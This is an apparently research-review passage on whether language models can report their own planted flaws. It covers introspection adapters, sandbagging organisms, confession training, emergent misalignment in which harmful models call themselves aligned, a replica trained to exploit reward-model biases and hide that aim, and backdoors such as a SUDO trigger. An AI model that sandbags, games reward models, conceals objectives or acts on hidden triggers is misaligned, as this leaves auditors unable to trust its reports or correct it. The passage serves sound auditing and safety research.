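Some of the false reports are alarming. For one cipher-trained organism, Shenoy and colleagues print a list of the five most likely behaviours, which another model compiled from the organism's many answers. The first item, that the organism plays down serious medical emergencies and discourages people from seeking help, is false, and the researchers describe it as a common hallucination of the adapter. The second item is the correct one, so the list counts as a success under their rules, but a developer who didn't know the answer would have started by investigating the medical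 claim.

The best test of whether true reports stand out from false ones involves sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to find them. Ten detection methods failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. Shenoy and colleagues took two of the sandbaggers and attached an adapter whose training had included sandbaggers. These models then claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

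Both sandbaggers made the claim more often than any of the non-sandbagging models, but a single such answer is weak evidence. The sandbaggers gave it only about twice as often as the other organisms did ($33.0/15.8 \approx 2.1$). If an auditor initially thought there was a 5% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such answer should raise that to about 10%. Asking the model more questions gives a better estimate of how often it makes the claim, but doesn't show how often a model that isn't sandbagging would make it.

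The content of the answers was mostly wrong, too. One sandbagger underperforms in general and the other only on tests of hacking skill. With the adapter attached, they typically reported getting some category of question wrong, such as current events, unless the prompt included a password. The sandbagging organisms in the adapter's training set follow this format. The two sandbaggers occasionally described general sandbagging, which was not in the training set, and this is the best sign that the adapter was detecting something real about the models.

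Shenoy and colleagues do not conclude that the adapter detects sandbagging. The two models may share an incidental feature with the adapter's training organisms, such as a response style or training method, and the adapter may have learned to associate that feature with sandbagging. They also had no harmless models of the right type for comparison. All the models behind the 15.8% have a planted flaw, so the false-confession rate of a model with nothing wrong with it is unknown.

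False confessions make auditing harder even when a true one is among them. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with a different tool, which steers a model's internal activity toward honesty. The steered models sometimes suggested misalignment that wasn't there, and the investigator agent could waste effort on these false leads. If false confessions are common enough, auditors may start to dismiss all confessions, including true ones.

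One remedy is to train the adapter on questions to which the answer is sometimes no. Shenoy and colleagues added yes/no questions about whether the model has a particular behaviour, and accuracy on these questions rose above 90%. This is promising, but the auditor must name the behaviour first. Even at 90% accuracy, asking about 50 flaws that a model lacks would produce about five false positives, assuming that errors are as common when the correct answer is no as when it is yes.

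### Was the knowledge already there?

Shenoy and colleagues infer that the adapter brings out an ability models already have rather than teaching them a new one. If they are right, model organisms that don't report what they learned may already meet the encoding condition but fail a later one.

Their main evidence is that very small adapters work. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter across all layers. Adding one fixed vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to roughly 2.4 times the rate without an adapter.

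The result with the vector is strong evidence that the information was in the organisms. The same vector goes into every organism, so it cannot contain the fact that one talks about tidal pools and another picks the cheapest home. The differences in their answers must come from their own weights. The same argument applies to a large shared adapter, as long as it was not trained on those organisms. The small adapters also show that little processing is needed to get at the information.

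It is less clear that the models could already *describe* their habits. Without an adapter, the rate of correct reports in the size test was under 10%. If the rate was similar here, multiplying it by 2.4 would still leave about three quarters of the answers without a correct report. The larger adapters do much better, but part of the improvement could come from a new skill of turning faint signs of a habit into a sentence about it. Similarly, a person who is shown recordings of their own conversations may learn to notice that they interrupt. They had the evidence before, but it would be odd to say that they knew.

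The researchers also examined the internal activity of one organism, which adds a caution label to every sentence, listing imaginary hazards and the protective gear required. They used the logit lens, which converts the activity in a model's middle layers into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. When the researchers asked the organism about itself, words related to the habit appeared in the middle layers even without the introspection adapter, but they lasted to the final layer only with the adapter.

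Shenoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model had the information ready but failed to state it. However, this organism adds caution labels to its answers on any subject, so words about hazards and gear are what one would expect if it was about to add a label to this answer too. They could be the start of the behaviour rather than a description of it. A better test would use an organism whose habit could not show up in the answer, such as one that only miscorrects spelling.

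The adapters show that organisms often contain usable information about their habits, which is enough to meet the encoding condition on a generous reading. They don't show that the organisms would have reported those habits if they had been more honest. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense, where a model has access to facts about itself that its training data alone could not supply.

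### Training for honesty alone

Other methods try to make the model more willing to share what it already knows about itself. In self-report fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In each conversation, the assistant answers a factual question, correctly half the time and wrongly otherwise. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. The researchers trained the model on the wrong answers as well as the admissions so that it would learn to admit its own mistakes.

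They tested the result in long tasks of 20 to 150 turns. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference, with secret instructions to use only American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. It also had instructions to keep this confidential. Afterwards an interrogator asked whether it had a hidden objective. The researchers scored the answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

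where $P$ is the share of confessions that were true and $R$ is the share of hidden objectives that the model confessed to. The ordinary GPT-4.1 never confessed and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average, and when it had no hidden objective it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning it gave between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task.

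These figures are far better than any for introspection adapters, but the task is much easier because it requires no knowledge of the model's own tendencies. The hidden objective was always in the system prompt, where the model could read it. The fine-tuned model confessed to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, and its success rates at the objective ranged from 45% to 100%. The low rate of false confessions has the same explanation, since the absence of a secret instruction is also visible in the prompt.

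A model has no text to read when its objective is stored in its weights. If Halden's rival had written "leave security holes for Halden Freight" into the assistant's system prompt, self-report fine-tuning would give an auditor a good chance of finding out. If the assistant had instead learned the habit from thousands of transcripts, honesty would help only if the assistant had also formed some description of the habit. We can't tell from the study how often models form such a description.

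Even when the model could see its objective, it sometimes failed to recognize that objective as what a question was asking about. Questions about whether the model had caused harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives or transparency. Li and colleagues point out that some of the objectives, like booking overpriced flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful. They also suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to call itself "harmful" or "unsafe". The model also denied having a secret objective or refused to answer more often when the interrogator skipped the opening multiple-choice question and asked more openly what the objective was.

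OpenAI's confession training applies a similar idea to reasoning models. After its answer, the model writes a confession, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and policies. The reward for the confession depends only on how honest it is and has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. This removes one motive for hiding a fault, but it doesn't help the model notice one. If the model misread an instruction, or believes a wrong date it gave, it will honestly report that it did everything properly.

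Confessions also concern an answer that the model has just written and can reread. After writing code for Halden, the assistant might reread it, notice that an input check is missing and admit as much. It could do this without knowing about its habit, since even a stranger reviewing the code could notice the missing check. In an interview with no Halden request, the assistant has no code to reread, so it would have to know about the habit to report it.

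## Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A habit like the Halden one is narrow, but fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can also make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models only to write insecure code, and the models then produced statements that they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers or on bad medical advice.

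An auditor can check for this kind of harm by asking the model whether it is harmful, without having to guess a customer's name or a cipher. But how informative the answer is seems to depend on which harmful data the model learned from.

### Self-ratings that follow the harm

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, to make them misaligned. They trained some copies on 800 wrong trivia answers and others on 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned each copy again, on correct answers or secure code, to realign it.

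At every stage, they gave the models 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each, and had a judge model score the most harmful one. They also asked the models to rate themselves on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. One of the four question formats was indirect. It required the model to answer an unrelated question in one language if the model was harmless and in another if the model was harmful.

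On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the average self-rating was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after fine-tuning on the harmful data, and 0.19 after the repair. Across all 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports are useful alongside behavioural tests but not sufficient on their own.

Much of that correlation probably comes from the contrast between untouched models and misaligned ones. The self-ratings do less well on the harder test of comparing misaligned models with each other. GPT-4.1 mini became about equally harmful after training on either dataset, scoring 0.60 after the trivia and 0.56 after the code (not a statistically significant difference). But its average self-rating was 0.67 after the trivia and only 0.28 after the code, so an auditor relying on the self-ratings would have thought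 the code-trained model much safer.

The repair also left a gap between self-ratings and behavior in the mini and nano trivia models. It reduced measured harmfulness by only about a sixth, while the average self-rating fell from 0.66 to 0.20. Some of that fall may be justified, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers, so a model could misbehave far less often than before and still score nearly as high. Even so, developers should be wary of taking a model's improved self-description as proof that a fix worked.

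### Six datasets, two self-descriptions

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked whether models' descriptions of themselves also match how harmful they are after training on other data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, advice on extreme sports, insecure code, security advice and legal advice. They measured harm with 350 questions about topics such as stereotypes and dangerous advice.

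To measure self-description, they showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions. Each pair described a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and they asked the model which it resembled more in its values and typical behaviour. They asked ten times for each pair, varying the order, and took the majority answer. They later repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Fine-tuned on | Qwen picks the misaligned description | Questions that drew a harmful answer from Qwen within ten runs | Llama picks the misaligned description |
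|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 81% |
| Medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 1% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% | 10% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models coherent personas, because their self-descriptions match their harmful behaviour, and the other three inverted personas. The security model gave harmful answers to more questions than any coherent model did, yet it picked the aligned description every time.

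One might object that these models mostly behave well and were right to say so. If a question draws a harmful answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one in ten runs is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

For the insecure-code model, this equals 65% when $p$ is about 0.10. Some questions draw harmful answers more easily than others, which can only raise the average rate above 0.10. The model may therefore have answered harmlessly up to nine times in ten, in which case it could defensibly call its *typical* behaviour aligned. But this objection doesn't explain why the two groups gave opposite answers at similar levels of harm. The same calculation gives minimum rates of about 30% for the security model and 22% for the legal model, compared with 18 to 23% for the coherent models.

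In a second task, each model saw its own earlier answer to a question next to an alternative, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. This doesn't seem to be a clean test of whether the models recognise their own writing, because their accuracy depended on whether their own answer was harmful. The financial, sports and medical models picked their own harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but picked their own harmless answers about as often as chance or less. The insecure-code model did the reverse, picking 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones. The security and legal models followed the same pattern.

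Neither group shows much sign of recognising their own writing. The unmodified Qwen had written each alternative to be the opposite of the real answer, so harmful answers were paired with harmless alternatives and vice versa. A model that always picks the more harmful text would therefore score near 100% on its harmful answers and near 0% on its harmless ones, whoever wrote them. A model that recognised its own writing would do well on both. The coherent models seem to have an idea of themselves as harmful and pick the more harmful text, which is why they are right on their harmful answers. The inverted models seem to have an idea of themselves as harmless and pick the more harmless text.

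This also limits how much the second task can confirm the first. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that a model might respond to surface features of the descriptions instead of identifying with either system, and they cite the agreement between the two tasks as evidence against this. But both tasks offer a choice between a harmful text and a harmless one, so a general tendency to choose one kind of text would also produce that agreement. It would help to ask the same models which description fits some other AI system.

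The inverted models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, while the original Qwen rated itself 0.04. The forced choice between two descriptions does not show this difference. An auditor who had asked the model the same questions before fine-tuning could notice the rise and investigate.

However, a higher self-rating may not mean that a model is more harmful, because other kinds of training can also change the rating. Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen first on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on the financial, medical or sports data. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers about as often.

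The split was the same with Llama, but weaker. Its inverted models gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen's and rated themselves as more misaligned. They picked their own harmful answers 25 to 41% of the time.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code can often describe their code as insecure. The descriptions in the two-system task concern stereotypes, discrimination and harmful advice, and none of the examples that Weckauff and colleagues print involves code. A model could correctly report that it writes insecure code and still deny the broader harmful behavior that came with it.

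### Answering in character

Harmful training can change how a model describes itself, even when none of the examples describe the model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, because predicting a speech or a story requires some model of the speaker. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. Every further training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

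In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues think goes somewhat too far, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a request and $y$ the reply in the training data, then

$$P(c \mid x,y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x,c)$$

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a decent one to write a given insecure reply. Three such replies multiply the odds by 1,000, to about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how insecure code alone could make a model hostile in conversations about other subjects.

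The account also explains why training on insecure code should not cause broad misalignment if the user asks for that code. A decent assistant would write it too, so the reply is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues report that adding such requests to the training prompts does prevent broad misalignment, at least on the usual tests.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features of four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to being an AI assistant. When the researchers strengthened individual features by hand, previously aligned models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

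If this is right, a model can call itself harmful without examining itself. Weckauff and colleagues point out that it only has to answer as a malicious assistant would. The repair in the GPT-4.1 experiments is also consistent with this explanation, since training on correct answers would make the model more likely to play a decent character, which would improve both its behaviour and its self-description. Vaugrante and colleagues think the close match between self-ratings and behaviour suggests that the models have a consistent internal representation of how they behave, but they accept that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned.

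A self-report produced this way is reliable to the extent that the same change in the model's character causes both the harm and the answer. If something else causes the harm, there is nothing to make the answer change as well.

The persona account has trouble explaining the inverted models, because a malicious character should call itself malicious whichever dataset produced it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much strengthening those that affect self-description. The inverted models may instead have taken on a deceptive character, which would deny being harmful. In that case they would know they were harmful but lie about it, and training for honesty might help. The raised self-ratings are some evidence against this, since a thoroughly deceptive model would rate itself as the original model does, but these experiments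 don't rule it out.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that a coherent bad character is involved. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. The original models gave one or two distinct kinds of answer. Most of the misaligned ones gave many more and often failed to name their real developer. Tagade and colleagues read this as a sign that the training had destabilised the aligned character without replacing it.

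The exception was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. Its answers about its identity were still consistent and correct unless the researchers told it to answer in the form of Python code. But it did little better than chance at distinguishing its own news summaries from another model's. So the model had changed in a way that a plain question about its identity did not reveal.

Instability alone seems unlikely to explain why the financial-advice model picked the misaligned description almost every time. The two findings can both hold, because a model may be confused about who built it and still consistently describe itself as harmful. The findings also match for training on insecure code, which left the self-description largely intact in GPT-4.1 on one test and in Qwen on another.

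### Harm and self-assessment inside the model

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for the inverted pattern in the models' internal activity. For each model they took the average activity $\bar h$ during harmful answers and subtracted the average during harmless ones. They did the same for self-ratings at the misaligned and aligned ends of the scale:

$$d_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad d_{\text{self}} = \bar h_{\text{rated misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{rated aligned}}$$

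The two directions were nearly orthogonal. Weckauff and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, but say the result suggests that a model encodes harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, so one can change without the other.

The two directions are nearly orthogonal in every model, including the coherent ones, so this result can't explain why only some models describe themselves wrongly. Almost any two unrelated measurements would give the same result, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The measurements also came from very different tasks. One task involved writing a full answer and the other mostly required a number or a label, so the self-assessment direction may partly reflect which label the model was about to write.

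Orthogonal directions can still change together. Harmful training could push a model along both at once, and something like this must have happened in the coherent models, since their harm and self-rated misalignment rose together. The experiment with claims of consciousness is better evidence that self-rating can change without much change in harm, because the researchers changed the training and the self-rating moved while the harm stayed almost the same.

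Comparisons between models are more informative. The harm direction in the medical model, which calls itself misaligned, had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with the harm directions in the legal and security models, which call themselves aligned. This makes it less likely that the inverted models are harmful in some unusual way that is especially hard to describe. The harm looks similar inside these models, but only the medical model's self-description changed along with it.

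### Which harm would escape

These results suggest that a self-report audit can detect harmful training that also changes how the model describes itself. If the training leaves that description unchanged, the model will probably describe itself as favourably as ordinary models do by default, and it may be answering honestly.

Weckauff and colleagues say it remains unclear which property of the training data determines whether a harmful model describes itself as aligned. Whether the harm is visible in plain language or hidden in code does not fully explain the difference. The legal and security datasets consist of advice, as the financial and medical ones do, yet they still produced inverted personas.

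Subject matter may not explain why some datasets produce coherent personas and others produce inverted ones. The financial, medical and sports datasets all come from one earlier study, the legal and security datasets from another, and the insecure code from a third. The datasets that produced coherent personas therefore come from different studies than those that produced inverted ones, and differences in style or severity could be responsible. The researchers also trained with a single random seed, so it is unknown whether repeated runs on the same data would always give the same persona. Results from six datasets and two model families are good evidence that inverted personas exist, but very little evidence of how common they are.

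Self-ratings also depend on the model. After training on insecure code, the full GPT-4.1 rated itself 0.59 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, while mini and nano rated themselves 0.35 and 0.25, close to the range for Qwen's inverted models. Larger models might report their misalignment more accurately, but three versions of one model are too few to tell. Even an auditor who knows exactly what data a model was trained on can't confidently predict whether it would call itself harmful.

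The persona account suggests that the most worrying harm is the kind a decent character could plausibly do. Suppose the Halden transcripts read like the work of a competent engineer who prefers short code and has been told that this customer does too. They would be weak evidence of malice, so the assistant would probably not take on a malicious character. It would still describe itself as careful and well-meaning while leaving the same security holes. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments did not vary how forgivable the harm was.

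Even when nobody has fine-tuned a frontier model to be harmful, its answers under questioning can be a poor guide to what it does during a long task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested said, when asked separately, that a certain cyberattack would harm real people, yet often went on with it in simulated tasks. This question was about an act, however, and not about the model's own character.

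The failure of self-report would matter little to an auditor of the six Qwen models, because their harmful behavior is frequent enough that ten answers to each question reveal most of it. Weckauff and colleagues warn, however, that a single answer to each question would understate it. The failure of self-report would matter more for a habit as rare as the Halden one.

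## A hidden objective behind many small behaviours

A model can also have dozens of minor habits that all serve one aim. An auditor would want to hear about the aim as well as the habits, because the aim predicts what the model will do when none of the known habits applies. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and other researchers have since put questions to a replica of it.

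### Reward models and their mistakes

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model can then score any answer, and the developers train the chat model to write answers that score highly.

Reward models make systematic mistakes, or biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* explains that some reward models give higher scores to answers that look good but are misleading or badly formatted. A common bias is towards agreement. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views, and chat models then learn to agree with users whether or not the users are right.

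Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, numbers with needless decimal places and answers that end by recommending a film, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. Most of the behaviours these biases favour are odd enough that a model would be unlikely to pick them up without this training.

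### How the researchers planted the aim

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the replica in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents.

Next, they collected several answers to each of many ordinary requests. For some of these answers, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan how to exploit the biases first. They threw away the plans and kept the final answers. A classifier then counted how many of the biases that could apply to an answer the model had actually exploited. The researchers paired the answers with the highest counts with those with the lowest, and used DPO to make the model favour the former. (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at this stage.)

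The researchers tried to filter out every example that involved five of the biases. The model had read about these five, and although nobody had rewarded it for exploiting them, it did so more often after training. Cooney and colleagues regard the same kind of result in the original model as some of the strongest evidence in the literature that a model organism holds the belief its makers intended.

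The last stage, concealment training, taught the model to prefer evasive answers to confessions. Evasion also fits the planted aim, because one of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF may have affected a model's behaviour.

### The auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave the original model to four teams without telling them its objective. Three teams found it. Between them they used behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find the objective.

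The model's direct answers about itself seem to have contributed little, but text it wrote in other roles could reveal its hidden objective. One technique has the model write the user's next message. Another has it continue a third-person passage about why "the assistant" is behaving strangely. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the first revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and the second in 11.4%. Neither is a self-report, because the model isn't answering as the assistant. In the replica, both techniques worked before concealment training but almost never worked afterwards.

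Anthropic has since run a blind game with three models that it trained to sabotage the company. It has also automated the auditor's role. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the researchers gave an investigator agent tools similar to those of the human teams and told it to find a model's misaligned behaviours and their root cause. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agents uncovered a model's hidden goal.

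### Sixteen habits and no aim

Shenoy and colleagues asked the replica 100 general questions. Without an introspection adapter, it reported 2 of the 52 behaviours. With the adapter, it reported 16, of which 15 were rewarded in training and one was among the five held out. It never reported optimising for reward-model scores.

The model admitted to one of the five held-out behaviours, but the documents had described that behaviour, so the model didn't have to work it out from its own conduct. We also can't infer much from one out of five about whether held-out behaviours are harder to report than the rewarded ones, of which the model admitted to 15 out of about 46.

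A few of the 16 could be correct by luck. The adapter often falsely reports that a model discourages people from seeking medical help, and if it did so here, that report could count as admitting the bias against recommending doctors. Luck is much less likely to explain an admission about putting country populations in brackets, another of the 52 behaviours.

The model also left out 36 of the behaviours, so it might have left out the aim by chance. If the aim had been as likely to come up as the average behaviour, the probability of never hearing about it would have been

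$$1-\frac{16}{52}\approx 0.69$$

The aim did not come up more easily than any single habit, even though it is connected to all of them. There are at least three possible reasons for this.

### Whether there was an aim to report

The training may have produced a collection of habits with no aim behind them. The spread to the five held-out biases is evidence against this. So is a feature that Sheshadri and colleagues found inside the replica. It is active when the model adds a needless decimal place, recommends a film or urges the user to vote, and also when the model reads the documents about these biases. (It isn't a pure signal, since in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text.)

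But both findings would also make sense if the model had learned only to do whatever the documents listed, since that list included the five held-out biases. A model with a general objective of getting high scores should also exploit a bias that is first described to it in a conversation.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by showing models news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference. They attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Training the Haiku organism added 11 percentage points to the gap between how often it followed a preference attributed to reward models and how often it followed one attributed to someone else. In the Llama replica the increase was small, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

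James Hoffend's *When Are Concealment Features Learned?*, an independent and apparently unreviewed test, found almost no difference. The replica followed a stated preference 80.0% of the time when the preference came from reward models, 80.0% when it came from peer reviewers and 78.4% when it came from general readers. However, I would not rely on these figures, because the scoring was crude.

An answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, for example, and the answers were not compared with answers to the same questions without a stated preference, so much of the 80% could be how the model writes anyway.

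A conversation from before the concealment training raises more doubt. When asked about its odd style, the replica attributed its film recommendations to biases in reward models. It added that reward models give extremely negative scores to answers that admit such things, which a model that strongly pursued high scores would hardly have written. It also called one of its habits common among language models and denied having any explicit rules. This looks like a partial failure of attribution, because the replica could connect its habits with reward models but presented the connection as a fact about how developers train such models rather than as a goal of its own.

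If the replica only does what is on the list, it would be exaggerating if it reported that it optimises for reward-model scores. An accurate report would be closer to "I do the things that, according to these documents, reward models score highly".

### What the concealment training targeted

The second possible reason is that the replica could state its aim but concealment training still stops it from doing so. Before that training, an automated interrogator readily got the replica to talk about reward-model biases. Afterwards, the interrogator almost never succeeded.

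To produce the evasive answers, the researchers instructed the model never to mention reward models and, if a user noticed a quirk, to pretend that it had a harmless purpose. The training therefore taught the model to hide the common cause of its quirks more strictly than the quirks themselves. In the conversation about its style, the retrained model admitted that it gives odds alongside percentages but hid the reason, saying that it finds this helpful. It did much the same with the adapter attached.

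The replica's answers to yes/no questions from Cooney and colleagues also suggest concealment. It answered no when asked whether it had an objective to show whatever behaviours it believes reward models rate highly, although the unmodified Llama answers yes. But it answered yes when asked whether it would exploit a new reward-model bias if someone told it about one, and the unmodified Llama answers no. Concealment training may have blocked direct statements of the objective but not all of its implications. However, the replica also reported a secret objective to take over the world, so no single answer is strong evidence.

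Hoffend looked for signs of concealment inside the model. An earlier post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, identified features that were more active for evasive answers than for confessions. Two of them seem to correspond to praising the question and to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Hoffend found that these two features showed the same difference in the replica only after concealment training. This is consistent with a learned habit of deflection, but Hoffend fed the model finished answers without the questions. The test therefore measured how the model processes evasive text, which may differ from what happens when someone interviews it.

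### An adapter that names one habit at a time

The third possible reason is how Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter. They paired each training organism with a description of one behaviour. The training data for the version they used on the replica also excluded their category of organisms with several planted habits. The adapter therefore had no examples in which the right answer was what a model's habits had in common. Given a model with dozens of habits, it would tend to describe one habit per answer, so 100 questions would produce a list of habits.

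Some of the descriptions did include a purpose. For instance, one of the harmful role-players had the label "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". The adapter was therefore trained, to some extent, to make models state the purpose of a habit, but only for one habit at a time.

The adapter's training also can't explain why the replica didn't disclose its aim without the adapter. Concealment training is the best explanation, because the model had discussed reward models freely beforehand. With the adapter attached, any of the three reasons could apply, and more than one probably does.

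### An experiment to separate them

Sheshadri and colleagues published the replica's weights from each stage of training, so anyone can attach the existing adapter to the version from before concealment training. To test the third reason, researchers would need a new adapter, which they could train on organisms that each have several habits serving one aim. The labels would state the aim, and none of the aims would involve reward models.

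For each case, the table gives the simplest prediction of whether the replica would state its aim. All four cases are consistent with what Shenoy and colleagues found using the existing adapter: after concealment training, the model did not state its aim.

| Reason for the silence | Existing adapter, before concealment training | New adapter, before concealment training | New adapter, after concealment training |
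|---|---|---|---|
| No aim to report | No | No | No |
| Concealment training | Yes | Yes | No |
| The adapter's training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both kinds of training | No | Yes | No |

The new adapter might learn to invent an aim for any model with several habits, so the researchers would need a control organism with the same 52 habits but no documents connecting them to reward models. They also should not count every mention of reward models as a success, because the replica could mention them before concealment training without describing an aim of its own.

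If all three answers are no, the model may still have an aim it cannot put into words. The way to check is to test whether it follows new preferences more often when they come from reward models, using better scoring than Hoffend's. It would also make sense to repeat the whole experiment on a model organism that clearly passes this test, because the Llama replica may not have the broad aim.

### Why a list of habits is not enough

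Suppose the Halden assistant admits that it leaves input checks out of Halden Freight's code. The developer retrains it, and Halden's code is now safe. But the habit came from a broader aim of getting the best possible marks from whatever automatic reviewer the customer uses, and Halden's reviewer favoured short code. The next customer is a clinic whose reviewer takes marks off for error messages, so the assistant starts writing code that hides errors. Its admission about Halden was true, but it gave the developer no reason to expect the hidden errors.

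More admissions of the same kind might not have helped. Let $L$ be a list of admitted habits, $G$ the hypothesis that one aim produced them and $B$ the hypothesis that they are separate. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G\mid L)}{P(B\mid L)}=\frac{P(L\mid G)}{P(L\mid B)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(B)}$$

If the model is equally likely to give the list under either hypothesis, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the auditor's odds do not change, even though the two hypotheses make very different predictions about the clinic.

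An auditor can still use a list of these habits to investigate further. Chocolate, decimal places and film recommendations have no obvious connection, but searching the replica's training data for all three would lead to the documents about reward models. An auditor without the data could change who is scoring the model's work, or what the scorer is said to like, and see whether the habits change too.

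## Backdoors whose trigger the model cannot name

An auditor can test for habits that a model admits to, but an admitted backdoor can be harder to test for because the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. If the model can't say what the trigger is, the auditor may be unable to reproduce the behaviour and may conclude that the admission was false.

### A definition, and three questions

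Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a backdoor by comparing a model's behaviour with and without the trigger. Let $C$ be the requests the backdoor is supposed to affect, such as requests for code. Let $\Psi(r)$ be 1 if the response $r$ shows the bad behaviour and 0 otherwise. A model $\pi$ has a backdoor with trigger $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C,\;r\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c\oplus s)}[\Psi(r)]\ge\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C,\;r\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}[\Psi(r)]\le\lambda$$

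where $c\oplus s$ is the request with the trigger added and $\alpha$ is much larger than $\lambda$. The first average is the rate of bad behaviour with the trigger and the second is the rate without it. One of their models complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word SUDO. It complied 79% of the time with the trigger and 14.5% of the time without it.

Some triggers can't be added to a request as a phrase. The model organism that gets maths wrong in English is triggered by the language of the whole message, so for that model $c\oplus s$ would have to be replaced with $t(c)$, the request after some change $t$. A trigger that nobody planted can also satisfy the inequalities, because they don't depend on anyone's intentions.

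An auditor may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, what the backdoor does, and what triggers it. In the notation above, a backdoor exists if some $\Psi$ and $s$ satisfy both inequalities, where $\Psi$ is what the backdoor does and $s$ is what triggers it. A full answer from the Halden assistant would say that it has a backdoor, that it writes insecure code, and that the name Halden Freight triggers this. It might be able to report the backdoor and the insecure code but not the trigger.

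### Naming the behaviour without the trigger

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked the same set of models for both the behaviour and the trigger. They developed Diff Interpretation Tuning, which the introspection adapter extends. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up its own topic, such as the NBA, but only if the user's message began with a code that started with the right three digits. They trained an adapter on 4,660 copies to make each one name its topic, and tested it on the other 100.

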